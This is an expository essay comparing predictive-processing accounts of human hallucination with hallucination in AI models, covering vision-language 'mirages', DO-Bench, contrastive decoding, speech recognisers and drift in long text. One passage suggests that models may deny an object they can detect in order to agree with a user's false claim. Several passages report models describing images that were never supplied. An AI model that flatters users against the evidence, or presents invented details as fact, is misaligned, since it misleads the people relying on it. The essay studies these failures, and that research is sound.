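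The link with *ν* has since appeared in a much larger sample. In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and ran an online version with 447 people from the general population. Participants who reported more hallucination-like experiences in daily life again heard more tones that weren't there and gave more weight to the prior. The effect was small. Participants one standard deviation higher in proneness weighted the prior about an eighth of a standard deviation more, on average. Albert Powers worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication.

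One conditioning experiment found the opposite, though the statistical evidence was weak. In *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations*, which used spoken words instead of tones, people more prone to hallucinations reported hearing fewer words that had not been played.

### When a strong expectation helps

If people prone to psychosis rely more on what they already know, they should do better at tasks where that knowledge is useful. *Shift toward prior knowledge confers a perceptual advantage in early psychosis* (Teufel, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2015) tested this with black-and-white pictures so degraded that they looked like random blotches. Participants judged whether each picture contained a person. They then saw colour photographs, including the originals of the degraded pictures, which could help them make sense of the blotches.

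Neuroscience News' *Making Sense of an Ambiguous World* reports that 18 people with very early signs of psychosis improved more than 16 healthy volunteers. Among another 40 healthy people, those who scored higher for psychosis-proneness tended to use prior knowledge more.

The prediction was risky because inattention or a general impairment would make people worse at the task. Medication would not explain the improvement in the participants with early psychosis, because they were not taking any. A greater readiness to say "yes" would not explain it either, because it would also produce mistakes on pictures without a person. However, the samples were small, and the task measured people's use of a helpful expectation, not hallucinations.

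A later experiment with similar pictures, *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs*, separated proneness to hallucinations from proneness to delusions. People more prone to hallucinations were especially good at using the original pictures to recover fine detail. People more prone to delusions could find a figure's general location but were poor at identifying its exact outline, although this finding is preliminary. The label "psychosis-prone" may therefore cover people who use prior knowledge in different ways.

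*Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* (Pokorny, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 800 adolescents and young adults. Those who reported more faces in degraded pictures also reported more speech in distorted recordings. A score combining the two correlated at 0.23 with symptoms such as unusual perceptions and suspicious ideas, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation. But every picture contained a face and every recording contained speech, so the experiment could not fully separate better detection from a habit of saying "yes". Pokorny and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this bias.

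### Loss of sight or hearing

The listener with poor hearing in the table had a normal prior, so the theory predicts that losing sensory evidence can lead to hallucinations even if a person's expectations stay the same. Clinical findings fit this prediction. In data that Collerton and colleagues reproduce, 75% of participants with eye disease reported visual hallucinations in the previous month, compared with 15% of controls. De Boer and colleagues cite a finding that each decibel of hearing loss in the better ear multiplies the odds of hallucinations by 1.02. At that rate, a 40-decibel loss would slightly more than double the odds.

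These findings also fit a simpler explanation that requires no strong expectation. Dolcini, in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, describes Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost sight see vivid and often bizarre images. According to the deafferentation theory, cells in the visual part of the brain become easier to activate when they receive less input, and begin to fire spontaneously. Later stages of vision process this activity as if it came from the eyes. The theory explains simple geometric patterns particularly well, but is less successful with complex scenes, where memory and expectation seem to contribute.

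Predictive processing also has trouble explaining bizarre images, since expectations formed by ordinary life should favour ordinary sights. Nor does a permanent loss of visual evidence explain why hallucinations come and go. Collerton and colleagues point out that eye damage is constant, yet only 4% of people with eye disease report continual hallucinations, and even for them each hallucination is temporary. Collerton and colleagues suggest that specific things in the surroundings may trigger an episode, and note that nobody has studied such triggers systematically.

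### Are priors in psychosis too strong or too weak?

Some researchers attribute psychosis to priors that are too weak. If the brain assigns little precision to its predictions, it gives too much weight to the prediction errors that ordinary sensations produce. A passing car or a stranger's cough then seems significant, and the person may form a strange belief to explain it. Tarasi and Romei (2026), in *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, describe an account that combines weak and strong priors, in which weak priors about sensations lead the brain to rely more heavily on high-level beliefs.

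According to *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, some studies comparing patients with schizophrenia to healthy people have found that the patients rely too much on priors, and others that they rely on them too little. Relying too much on priors may be linked to having hallucinations rather than to the diagnosis of schizophrenia. Powers and colleagues' results support this, because *ν* was higher in people who heard voices, whether or not they were ill.

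Williams, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis*, gave 621 people eleven tasks, including the conditioned-hallucination task. Two measures made separate contributions to predicting a high-risk person's estimated chance of developing a psychotic disorder, and both concerned how people learn that their surroundings are changing. The weight of the prior made no separate contribution. This fits the earlier finding that slow learning about change was associated with illness, and it does not count against a link between strong priors and hallucinations in particular.

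The kind of prior also matters. Tarasi and Romei gave healthy adults a cue before each trial, such as an arrow that correctly predicted the direction of moving dots 70% of the time. Eighty people did a detection task and 62 did the motion task. In both tasks, people with more psychosis-like experiences gave less weight to the stimulus and more to the cue. The influence of earlier trials differed between the tasks. In the detection task, people are usually biased against reporting what they have just been shown, and this bias was weaker in those with more psychosis-like experiences. In the motion task, people with more of these experiences were biased against repeating their own previous answer.

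*Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) compared expectations from two sources. Before hearing distorted words, the 100 participants either made their own guess or received one from the experimenters. Both kinds of guess were equally reliable, being right half the time. Participants more prone to hallucinations were more influenced by their own wrong guesses and made less use of the experimenters' correct ones.

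If people prone to hallucinations gave too much weight to priors in general, both kinds of guess would have had more influence on them. The result suggests that they instead put too much trust in what their own minds have produced, which brings the theory closer to an older competing theory.

### Inner speech that seems to come from outside

The rival account begins with inner speech, the silent talking that accompanies much of everyday thought. De Boer and colleagues describe a process called corollary discharge, which normally marks inner speech as one's own. Roughly, when the brain issues a command to speak, even silently, it also sends a copy to the areas that process sound. If this fails, the person still has the inner speech but experiences it as somebody else's voice.

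This is a failure of reality monitoring, the ability to tell whether information came from outside or from oneself. It doesn't require overly strong expectations about the outside world. Dolcini traces an early version of this idea to Ralph Hoffman, who proposed in 1986 that hallucinated voices are ordinary verbal images that feel unintended because of a fault in planning speech. An image that doesn't fit what the person is trying to do may then seem to come from someone else.

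Mislabelled inner speech explains why people with schizophrenia so often hear words, and why the voice seems to belong to another person. It explains less well why a checkerboard should make someone hear a tone. Strong priors easily explain the tone, but a strong expectation of hearing speech does not by itself explain why a voice comments on what the listener is doing.

Powers and colleagues considered whether poor reality monitoring could explain their results. Voice-hearers did need less evidence to report a tone, which some researchers interpret as poor monitoring, but their confidence tracked their accuracy about as well as other people's did. Batkovskyte and colleagues would combine the reality-monitoring and strong-prior accounts. They suggest that the brain may assign too much precision to material it has generated itself, especially when the sound is unclear. If so, failing to recognise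 one's own speech and giving too much weight to priors may be two descriptions of the same fault.

### Can the theory fit any result?

It is hard to say what result would refute predictive processing if strong priors, weak priors, a mixture of the two at different levels and a preference for one's own guesses all count as versions of it. In the experiment with spoken words, for example, hallucination-prone people reported fewer absent words. The paper's suggested explanation is that conditioning might have strengthened everyone's expectations and so hidden the differences between individuals. That may be true, but it allows a theory of strong expectations to survive a result opposite to the one it predicts.

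Buck and colleagues make the charge from inside the field, and include some of their own earlier work in it. They argue that theories of hallucination are too vague and that researchers seldom test them against each other. To show what a precise version would look like, they simulated a listener who updates an expectation after every trial:

new expectation = old expectation + *α* × prediction error

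The learning rate *α* is a number between 0 and 1. In the simulation, a low *α* represents a strong prior, because a listener with a low *α* holds on to old expectations. The simulation had to reproduce two well-established findings. People prone to hallucinations report more signals in general, and they are more confident when they report one that is absent.

A low learning rate alone produced neither effect, but it produced both when the listener also began with a bias towards expecting a signal. A simplified calculation shows why both the low rate and the bias are necessary. Suppose a listener expects a tone on 80% of trials, but tones come on only half of them. If she corrects a tenth of the remaining gap on each trial, her expectation falls to about 54% after 20 trials, and her bias has almost gone. If she corrects only a hundredth, it is still about 75%. If she had expected tones on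 half the trials from the start, learning slowly would not have given her a bias.

"Strong prior" therefore covers at least two hypotheses, one of which fails this test. Others pass, including the hypothesis that a listener learns more from hearing a signal than from its absence. Buck and colleagues found that standard experiments cannot distinguish the hypotheses that pass, because signals occur at a constant rate and participants usually earn rewards just for being right. They propose a task that separately varies how often a signal occurs and how likely a "yes" is to earn an extra reward. In that task, the hypotheses predict different, and in some cases opposite, changes in confidence over a series of trials.

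The spider experiment by Martin and colleagues shows how flexible the theory is and suggests a way to limit that flexibility. They paired the tones with pictures of either spiders or flowers, and predicted that the threat would either increase or reduce conditioned hallucinations overall, but it did neither. Among people who saw spiders, those who feared them more seemed to report more tones that weren't played early on and fewer later. Martin and colleagues suggest that fear made people both learn and unlearn the association faster. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, but it can be tested. The pattern should reverse if the experimenters begin with a weak association and strengthen it later.

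Individual hypotheses within predictive processing can therefore fail, and some have. The general claim that perception combines expectation with evidence is much harder to test, and on its own it predicts little about who will hallucinate or when.

### What a system needs for the explanation to apply

The explanation applies only to a system that has a prior, meaning an expectation about the particular thing in question that exists before the current evidence has its effect. In the tone experiment, the checkerboard supplied the expectation of a tone.

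The system also needs separate evidence that can contradict the prior. A chatbot that answers a question about a stranger's birthday from its parameters alone has none. The question contains no information about the date, so giving too much weight to the prior cannot explain the error. The model behind the New Mexico brief did have a transcript that could have contradicted its prior, and models that take images or sound also receive such evidence.

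Finally, the balance between prior and evidence must be adjustable. A researcher should be able to change the weight of one without changing the content of either, and the error rate should change as the formula predicts. De Boer and colleagues compare a language model's temperature setting with dopamine, a chemical messenger that may regulate precision in the brain. They call the analogy functional, but it does not meet this condition. Temperature affects only the choice of a token, after the model has combined its expectations with whatever evidence it has, so it does not transfer weight from the prior to the evidence.

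## Expectation against evidence in models that take images and sound

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. In most designs, an encoder converts the image into tokens, and the model processes them together with the words of the question. The perceptual analogy is most likely to hold for these models because the image can contradict what the model expects from its training on text. If it holds, misleading expectations should produce more errors, clearer images should produce fewer, and an engineer should be able to adjust how much the model relies on its expectations relative to the image.

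### Misleading claims and closer views

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied expectation and evidence separately in *DO-Bench*. They generated 124 everyday scenes, each containing one object that was unusual for the setting. They also edited out an object that one would expect there. Models had to answer only yes or no when asked whether each object was in the picture.

Wang and colleagues changed the expectation by keeping the image fixed and varying the text. For the object that was present, they gave the model either the question alone or the question after a false claim. The claim began "I suspect there is no", "I believe there is no" or "I am certain there is no", followed by the object's name. They changed the evidence by using the question alone and cropping the image, first to the object and its neighbours and then to the object itself.

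As the claim became more confident, many open models more often denied that the object was there. Most models denied it less often in closer views. A smaller test with 50 real photographs showed the same trends.

| Model | Present objects recognised in cropped views | Resistance to misleading text (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89% | 8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 89% | 37 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88% | 64 |
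| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 91 |

All five models recognise the object about equally well in a close-up, but their resistance to misleading text varies widely. The resistance score is 100 minus the average error rate across the four wordings, for both present and missing objects. It includes errors on the plain question, so a low score does not come only from accepting the misleading text.

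Wang and colleagues also tested four sizes of InternVL2.5 with every combination of wording and view. A closer view reduced denials for every wording, and a more confident claim increased them in every view. For most of these models, a close-up reduced the denial rate by about the same amount whatever the user had claimed.

The precision formula predicts a different pattern, in which a misleading expectation should matter less in a close-up. If the prior has a precision of 4, for example, raising the precision of the evidence from 1 to 4 cuts the prior's weight from 0.8 to 0.5. But the formula is for estimating a quantity, and DO-Bench asks yes-or-no questions. For those, Bayesian inference adds the prior and the evidence as log-odds, where the log-odds of "yes" is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no". That would produce roughly separate effects, provided the error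 rates are not close to 0% or 100%. Any other system that adds two influences would do the same, so this result is weak evidence for predictive processing in particular.

### Is a user's claim a prior or a social cue?

The claims in DO-Bench come from the user. Changing "I suspect" to "I am certain" makes the user sound surer but does not change how common the object is in such a scene. Post-training rewards answers that people prefer, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. A model could therefore detect the object and still deny that it is there. The tone experiments have a similar problem, because a participant could say "yes" without having heard anything.

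A user's claim can also be evidence, since people are often right about their own pictures. DO-Bench does not separate the effects of trust in the user, agreement with the user and expectations about the scene. An experiment could attribute the claim to a third person and have the user reject it. If models deny the object mainly to agree with the user, the denials should then largely disappear.

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, avoided the problem by leaving out the claim. They asked each model a multiple-choice question without the picture and recorded its answer as its prior. They then added the picture and counted how often the model kept its answer, using only questions where the picture showed that answer to be wrong. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most of the leading models they tried said 114, the correct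 answer.

The test has 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes. When a picture contradicted the model's prior, GPT-5.5 kept its original answer 26% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. The worst of the small open models kept its original answer 72% of the time.

GPT-5.5 answered about 70% of these questions correctly, and its original answer accounts for 26 of the 30 percentage points of error. If its mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the original answer would have accounted for only 10. The perceptual account therefore predicts which wrong answer the model gives, which the theorem about pretraining does not. These results do not show whether the prior was too strong or the visual evidence too weak, because a model that could hardly make out the picture would also fall back on its original answer, like the listener with poor hearing.

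In all six open model families that Ma and colleagues tested, the largest model kept its prior less often than the smallest. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the rate fell from 63% to 37%. The largest models still make these errors, however, and Ma and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not solve the problem. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they used to test the effect of more reasoning, to think step by step, the rate rose from 43% to 48%.

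Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, investigated whether models miss the evidence in an image or fail to use it. They gave models captions with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The photograph for this caption showed women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. All five models were more likely to err with the image present when they had more strongly preferred the wrong word from the text alone.

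Fang and colleagues then asked simpler questions about the same pictures. When Gemma 3 4B had kept its wrong word, it still answered 93% of the time that the right thing, such as soccer, was in the picture, but it rejected the misleading description, such as women playing volleyball, only 16% of the time. When the image had corrected its first guess, the figures were 99% and 60%. Fang and colleagues infer that a model can recognise the evidence and still answer against it. However, the correct answer was always "yes" for the right thing and "no" for the misleading description, so a tendency to say "yes" could explain part of the result.

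### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the evidence completely by asking models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested described visual details without expressing doubt over 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage.

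Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate for a car and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

These tests used APIs, the interfaces that connect models to developers' own software. The companies' chat interfaces detected missing images more often. But when Asadi and colleagues added the words "Number of attachments: 1", mirages became about as common in the chat interfaces as in the APIs.

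In the precision formula, missing evidence has a precision of zero, so the estimate is the prior. That fits the content of a mirage but not the confidence with which models present it, because an estimate based only on the prior should be less certain than one that an image also supports. The fault in a mirage is that the model treats absent evidence as present, which makes the model more like a blind patient who denies being blind than a listener who expects a tone.

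With good expectations, a model can answer many questions about an image correctly without seeing it. On six image and video benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. Chance accounts for some of this, since a random choice among five options is right 20% of the time. The wording of the questions accounts for more. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

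Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image, which left only about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining questions from a microscopy benchmark, the models' accuracy with images was 15–23%, compared with 62–69% on the full set. On the remaining questions from a benchmark of college subjects, it was 67–73%. The selection leaves a harder set of questions, but the contrast between the two benchmarks suggests that how much models gain from an image depends heavily on the field.

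GPT-5.1 did worse on three of the benchmarks when the instructions said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. The precision formula doesn't explain this, because the questions are the same and the image is missing in both conditions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if it had an image, but not when it guesses. They tested only one model with one wording and did not examine the model's internals. The instruction to guess may simply have changed how the model reasoned.

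### What later work found about mirages

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 question-image pairs. A quarter of the pairs had the right image, and the rest had a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated one. The mirage rate was a share of all pairs, so it could not exceed 75%. It was 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4. These rates may be too high, because the automatic judge looked only for expressions of doubt and so would count an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage.

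A separate program that checks whether the image matches the question reduced the rate to 7.5%. Combining its output with other signals, including the model's own judgement of the match, reduced the rate to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues explain mirages by how developers train the models. A model that ignores the image does worse in training only to the extent that the image adds information to the question. If the question nearly settles the answer, the extra penalty is small. Nor do the training examples include missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model how to respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues propose that it answers as if it had filled in the likeliest image:

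*p*(answer | question, no image) ≈ *p*(answer | question, likeliest image)

This could also explain why mirages so often show disease. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked for diagnoses from scans and other medical images that were missing, it named diseases more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis. Ahmed and colleagues point out that images enter collections because they show something noteworthy, so the image most likely to accompany a medical question may well show an illness.

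Ahmed and colleagues tested the explanation by training models on the missing cases. They paired each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and an unrelated one. For the last three, the correct response was to decline to answer. They predicted that mirages would disappear for blank images and remain mainly for wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

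Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. In every run, wrong images of the same kind caused the most remaining errors. But the trained models also declined some valid questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined about 3% of them before training and 15% after, averaged over four runs.

The results depended heavily on which training examples Ahmed and colleagues used. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the mirage rate at 77%. Adding only blank images to the valid examples eliminated mirages on blanks but left the rate at 92% on wrong images. The model needed examples of the particular ways evidence can be missing. This successful prediction came from an analysis of training, not from research on the brain.

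It is still unclear whether a model that describes a missing picture has anything like a picture inside it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it internally represents visual content that is not there, which would be closer to a perceptual hallucination.

Ben-Levi and colleagues called an answer mirage-like if the model gave almost the same one without the image. They trained linear probes to separate these answers from others, using pairs of nearly identical questions about the same image. On radiology questions, the probes were right about three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. But their definition of mirage-like would also include a correct answer that was easy to guess. They leave a causal test of the two kinds of answer to future work.

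### Invented speech

Speech recognisers resemble participants in the tone experiments more closely, since both report what they detect in a sound. De Boer and colleagues base their comparison on a 2024 study of Whisper, which sometimes inserted violent phrases, repeated words or phrases endlessly, or produced text in another language when the user had specified English. Recording conditions matter a great deal, since de Boer and colleagues also cite rates of severe transcription errors from about 1% in controlled settings to 80% in some real applications.

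Whisper seems to rely mostly on what it learned in training when the sound is unclear or missing. For unclear speech, this matches the case of the listener with poor hearing.

Unlike unclear speech, a clear recording of silence is strong evidence that nobody spoke, and a system that weighed it properly would write nothing. If Whisper's training rarely paired silence with an empty transcript, Ahmed and colleagues' explanation of mirages would account for the words it invents during silence better than weak evidence does. The two explanations can be tested against each other by training on silent recordings with empty transcripts. This should stop these inventions, as training on blank images stopped mirages on blanks, but do much less for unclear speech.

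### Subtracting the expectation

Engineers have developed a remedy that changes the balance between prior and evidence directly. In contrastive decoding, the software runs the model twice, once with the image and once without it or with a distorted version. It then favours words that the image has made more likely. For each possible next word, the score is

score = (1 + *α*) × ln *p*(word | image, text) − *α* × ln *p*(word | text)

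Here *α* is a number that the engineer chooses. When it is zero, the model answers as usual. The formula can be rearranged to show what the subtraction does:

score = ln *p*(word | image, text) + *α* × [ln *p*(word | image, text) − ln *p*(word | text)]

The bracket measures how much the image has raised or lowered the word's probability. Suppose a model has only two options for the beach caption. From the text alone, it gives "volleyball" 80% and "soccer" 20%. The image changes this to 60% and 40%, so the model still chooses "volleyball". With *α* at 1, the software squares each word's probability with the image and divides the result by its probability without the image. This gives 0.36/0.8 = 0.45 for "volleyball" and 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 for "soccer". Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 36% and 64%, so the model chooses "soccer".

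If the text-only prediction is the model's prior, and the full prediction combines that prior with the image by Bayes's rule, contrastive decoding is exactly a reweighting of precision. It multiplies the precision of the evidence by 1 + *α* and leaves the prior unchanged. The listener with a strong expectation had a prior precision of 4, an evidence precision of 1 and an estimate of 0.8. With *α* at 3, her evidence precision would rise to 4 and her estimate would fall to 0.5. Contrastive decoding therefore meets the requirement that temperature does not, because it changes the weight of the evidence without changing its content.

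The equivalence has limits. According to predictive processing, the brain adjusts precision to the reliability of the source, but *α* normally stays the same whether a photograph is sharp or blurred. Language models also do not necessarily combine text and images by Bayes's rule. If the image has misled the model, the subtraction makes the error worse.

Visual contrastive decoding, which Sicong Leng and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the model a second time on a distorted image. Its results were mixed when *FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other remedies. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut the share of captions with an invented object from 57% to 27%, but on the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised the share from 50% to 59%. It also reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 85% to 81% on questions about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, although a remedy for overly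 strong expectations should help most with these questions.

Guo and colleagues' own remedy acts inside the model. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, including those of the image. It also has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and appears to store factual knowledge. In LLaVA, they found that attention pushed towards the correct answer even when the model went wrong, but that the feed-forward parts of some later layers pushed the other way. FADE weakens the feed-forward contribution in selected layers:

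output = state after attention + (1 − *α*) × feed-forward contribution

In this formula, *α* is the fraction of the contribution removed. FADE can remove useful knowledge as well as lower the prior's weight, because the same feed-forward layers pushed strongly towards the truth in correct answers. The analysis used just 50 questions, and the model got only ten wrong. FADE's benefits are usually small. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 50% to 47% for LLaVA but rose from 29% to 31% for the newer InternVL3-8B.

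Guo and colleagues developed FADE by measuring what each part of the model contributes, not by arguing from neuroscience. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses words such as "perception", "memory" and "visual amnesia", but its argument also rests on measurements inside models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that the ten image tokens with the most attention received 36% of it in hallucinated answers, compared with 20% in faithful ones. Many of these tokens came from uninformative background. Their method redirects attention to relevant parts of the image and adds a form of contrastive decoding. Predictive processing can describe what such remedies do, but neither team needed it to develop them.

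Another approach changes the expectation. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on sentences describing rare but real exceptions to its high-confidence expectations. The share of conflicts in which it kept its text-only answer fell from 43% to 35%, compared with 39% for visual contrastive decoding. In predictive processing terms, the training made the prior less precise and left the evidence unchanged.

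### When the evidence is a document, or missing altogether

In a text-only model, a document such as the New Mexico transcript can take the place of the image. The same subtraction then compares the model's predictions with and without the document.

An answer that contradicts a document and one that contradicts a picture can look alike, but they may come from different faults inside the model and so need different repairs. According to Guo and colleagues, ReDeEP, a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, has to intervene in two places because attention fails to retain the document's content. In their own tests with images, attention remained reliable.

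An investigator could apply Ma and colleagues' procedure to the New Mexico brief by asking ChatGPT about the witnesses many times, with and without the transcript. If ChatGPT often invented police officers without the transcript and continued to do so with it, its expectation would be overriding the evidence. If it invented them only with the transcript, a misreading of the document would be a more likely cause.

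This comparison is impossible when a text model recalls a stranger's birthday from its parameters, because there is no second input to remove. The predictions with and without evidence are identical, so the bracketed term in the contrastive formula is zero and changing *α* does not affect the answer.

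## Error signals in brains and in models

"Correction" covers several processes, and text models lack only some of them. When a model recalls a birthday from its parameters, for example, it has no second input that could show the date to be wrong. Many writers see this as the main difference between models and people, arguing that the world keeps correcting people's expectations while nothing corrects a model's.

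### Three kinds of correction

Lasting correction changes the system itself. A commuter who misses her train because the timetable has changed will expect the new time tomorrow. Momentary correction changes only the present estimate. If she mistakes a man on the platform for her brother, she sees her error when he turns round, but her knowledge of what her brother looks like stays the same. Action feedback comes from comparing the result of an action with what one expected, as when she pulls a carriage door expecting it to open and finds it locked. This may change her present estimate, her later expectations or both.

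Action is central to active inference, an extension of predictive processing. Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024) explain in *Active inference goes to school* that a system can reduce prediction error either by revising its expectations to fit the input or by acting to make the input fit its expectations. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold can ask for a blanket.

Pretraining consists of lasting correction. The penalty −ln *p* falls fastest when the raw score of each token *i* changes in proportion to

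*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the token, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for every other. Suppose the model gives "mat" 70% and "map" 10%, and the text has "map". The difference is +0.9 for "map" and −0.7 for "mat", and the training procedure adjusts the parameters accordingly. This is a prediction error in the strict sense, but the only thing that can correct the model here is text.

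Pretraining also includes momentary correction, because the model always continues from the real text. If it predicts "mat" where the text has "map", it makes its next prediction from the text with "map". Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, points out that this correction ends when the model answers users, because it then has to continue from its own output.

The table compares four systems. An agent here is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

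| System | Lasting correction | Momentary correction | Action feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Yes | Yes, from the senses | Yes |
| Model in pretraining | Yes | Yes, from the real text | No |
| Chat model without tools | Usually none | Only from what users write or supply | Only from users' replies |
| Agent with tools | Usually none during the task | Yes, from search and tool results | Yes, when it acts and sees the result |

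During post-training, developers can let a model act, show it the result, score the outcome and adjust its parameters. When a deployed agent receives a tool result, the result stays in its context and can influence every later step. The main difference from a brain is that the agent's parameters are unchanged once the conversation is over.

### Active inference and the missing loop

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and three colleagues argue that acting on the world constantly tests an organism's expectations, and that this gives it a basis for understanding that passively trained AI lacks. Andy Clark, one of those colleagues, makes the point more simply in his Time essay *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), where he compares a text model to someone who can read the results of every past experiment but cannot run a new one. Clark sees his cat and his furniture together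 every day although neither causes the other, but he can learn what causes a scratch by treading on the cat's tail.

Clark wrote that text models had no practical ability to intervene in the world, which is no longer true of agents that run code. His argument also concerns understanding more than accuracy. Experiments help people learn about causes, but neither experiments nor a lifetime of handling objects will reveal a stranger's birthday, which is arbitrary and has to be asked for or looked up.

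Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, think the difference is one of degree. Models do act, because their text affects users, software and the web. In 2023, they mostly lacked a quick way to perceive those effects. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways this feedback could reach models: a model's published text could enter its successor's training data, developers could train on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously while in use.

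A closed loop does not necessarily make a model more truthful. Suppose a model invents a quotation, the quotation spreads across the web, and the next model trains on it. The next model will predict the web better, but the quotation will still be false. Active inference allows for this, since a system can reduce prediction error by changing the world to match its predictions. A language model's penalty depends on how well it predicts text, so changing the text can reduce the penalty.

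Kulveit and colleagues also offer an explanation of hallucination. They ask the reader to imagine hearing nothing but other people's conversations, switching every few minutes between years, places and speakers. If someone says, "And she drew her sword," the listener has to consider that this may be history, a fantasy tale or a video game. A person always perceives from one place at one time, but a model learns from text without a fixed vantage point, so we should expect some mixing of fact and fiction. They infer that presenting training documents in a more orderly and stable context would reduce hallucination. They did not test this prediction, which does not follow from the theorem about pretraining.

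### Does a model's text drift away from fact?

Barros traces hallucinations in people and models alike to a predictive system without strong enough corrective signals. The paper contains no experiments. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Perception stays accurate because the world continually corrects it.
2. A model that is writing text receives no such correction.
3. Its text therefore drifts away from fact.

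The first premise is well supported for looking and listening, though people sometimes discount the evidence, as Barros accepts. But a model answering from its parameters is doing something more like remembering. A person asked for a stranger's birthday also gets no correction from her senses, yet she normally says she doesn't know.

The second premise is false for an agent that searches, but it holds for a model working from its parameters. Suppose such a model gives a birthday in March a probability of 60% and one in May 40%, and the software happens to select May. The word "May" is now in the context and will influence everything that follows. But it came from the model's own probabilities and adds no evidence about the birthday, so the probability of May should still be 40%.

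Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that uncorrected errors lead to more errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and checked each statement against Wikipedia and Google. The evidence supported 94.5% of the statements in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500 words, a decline that looks like drift.

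To find out whether early errors caused the decline, Zhao and colleagues altered the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue. In one case they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The rest of the text was no less accurate, with 91.2% of statements supported, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. The length of the preceding text also made almost no difference.

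The amount the model had to write about one topic did matter. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on either a person's early life or their career with 400 words divided equally between the two. Dividing the words raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.3%. They attribute this to the model using its most reliable facts first and then turning to less certain ones. A shortage of knowledge like this would affect later text even if everything before it were correct.

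The planted errors were mild, however. A birth date that is wrong by a year hardly limits what a biographer can say about a film career. An invented police officer might lead to more errors, because the account would also need the officer's statement, a role in the investigation and perhaps a cross-examination.

In some long tasks, a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports this effect in a test where models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. Asking the models to verify their work did not fully solve the problem, but deleting older turns helped considerably, because the models then saw fewer of their own mistakes. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were just as susceptible, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering, even without any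 external correction.

A model's own text can also improve its output. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had models generate random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. The numbers were biased at first, but the bias shrank when the models continued from sequences they had generated themselves. Without correction, a model's text can therefore get worse, stay the same or get better, depending on the task.

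### Search results and invented actions

Searching gives an agent a source of correction while it is answering, but only if the result changes the answer. A model working from its parameters alone lacks this correction. The model used for the New Mexico brief had a transcript and still invented witnesses. Kalai and colleagues' bound also covers models that search.

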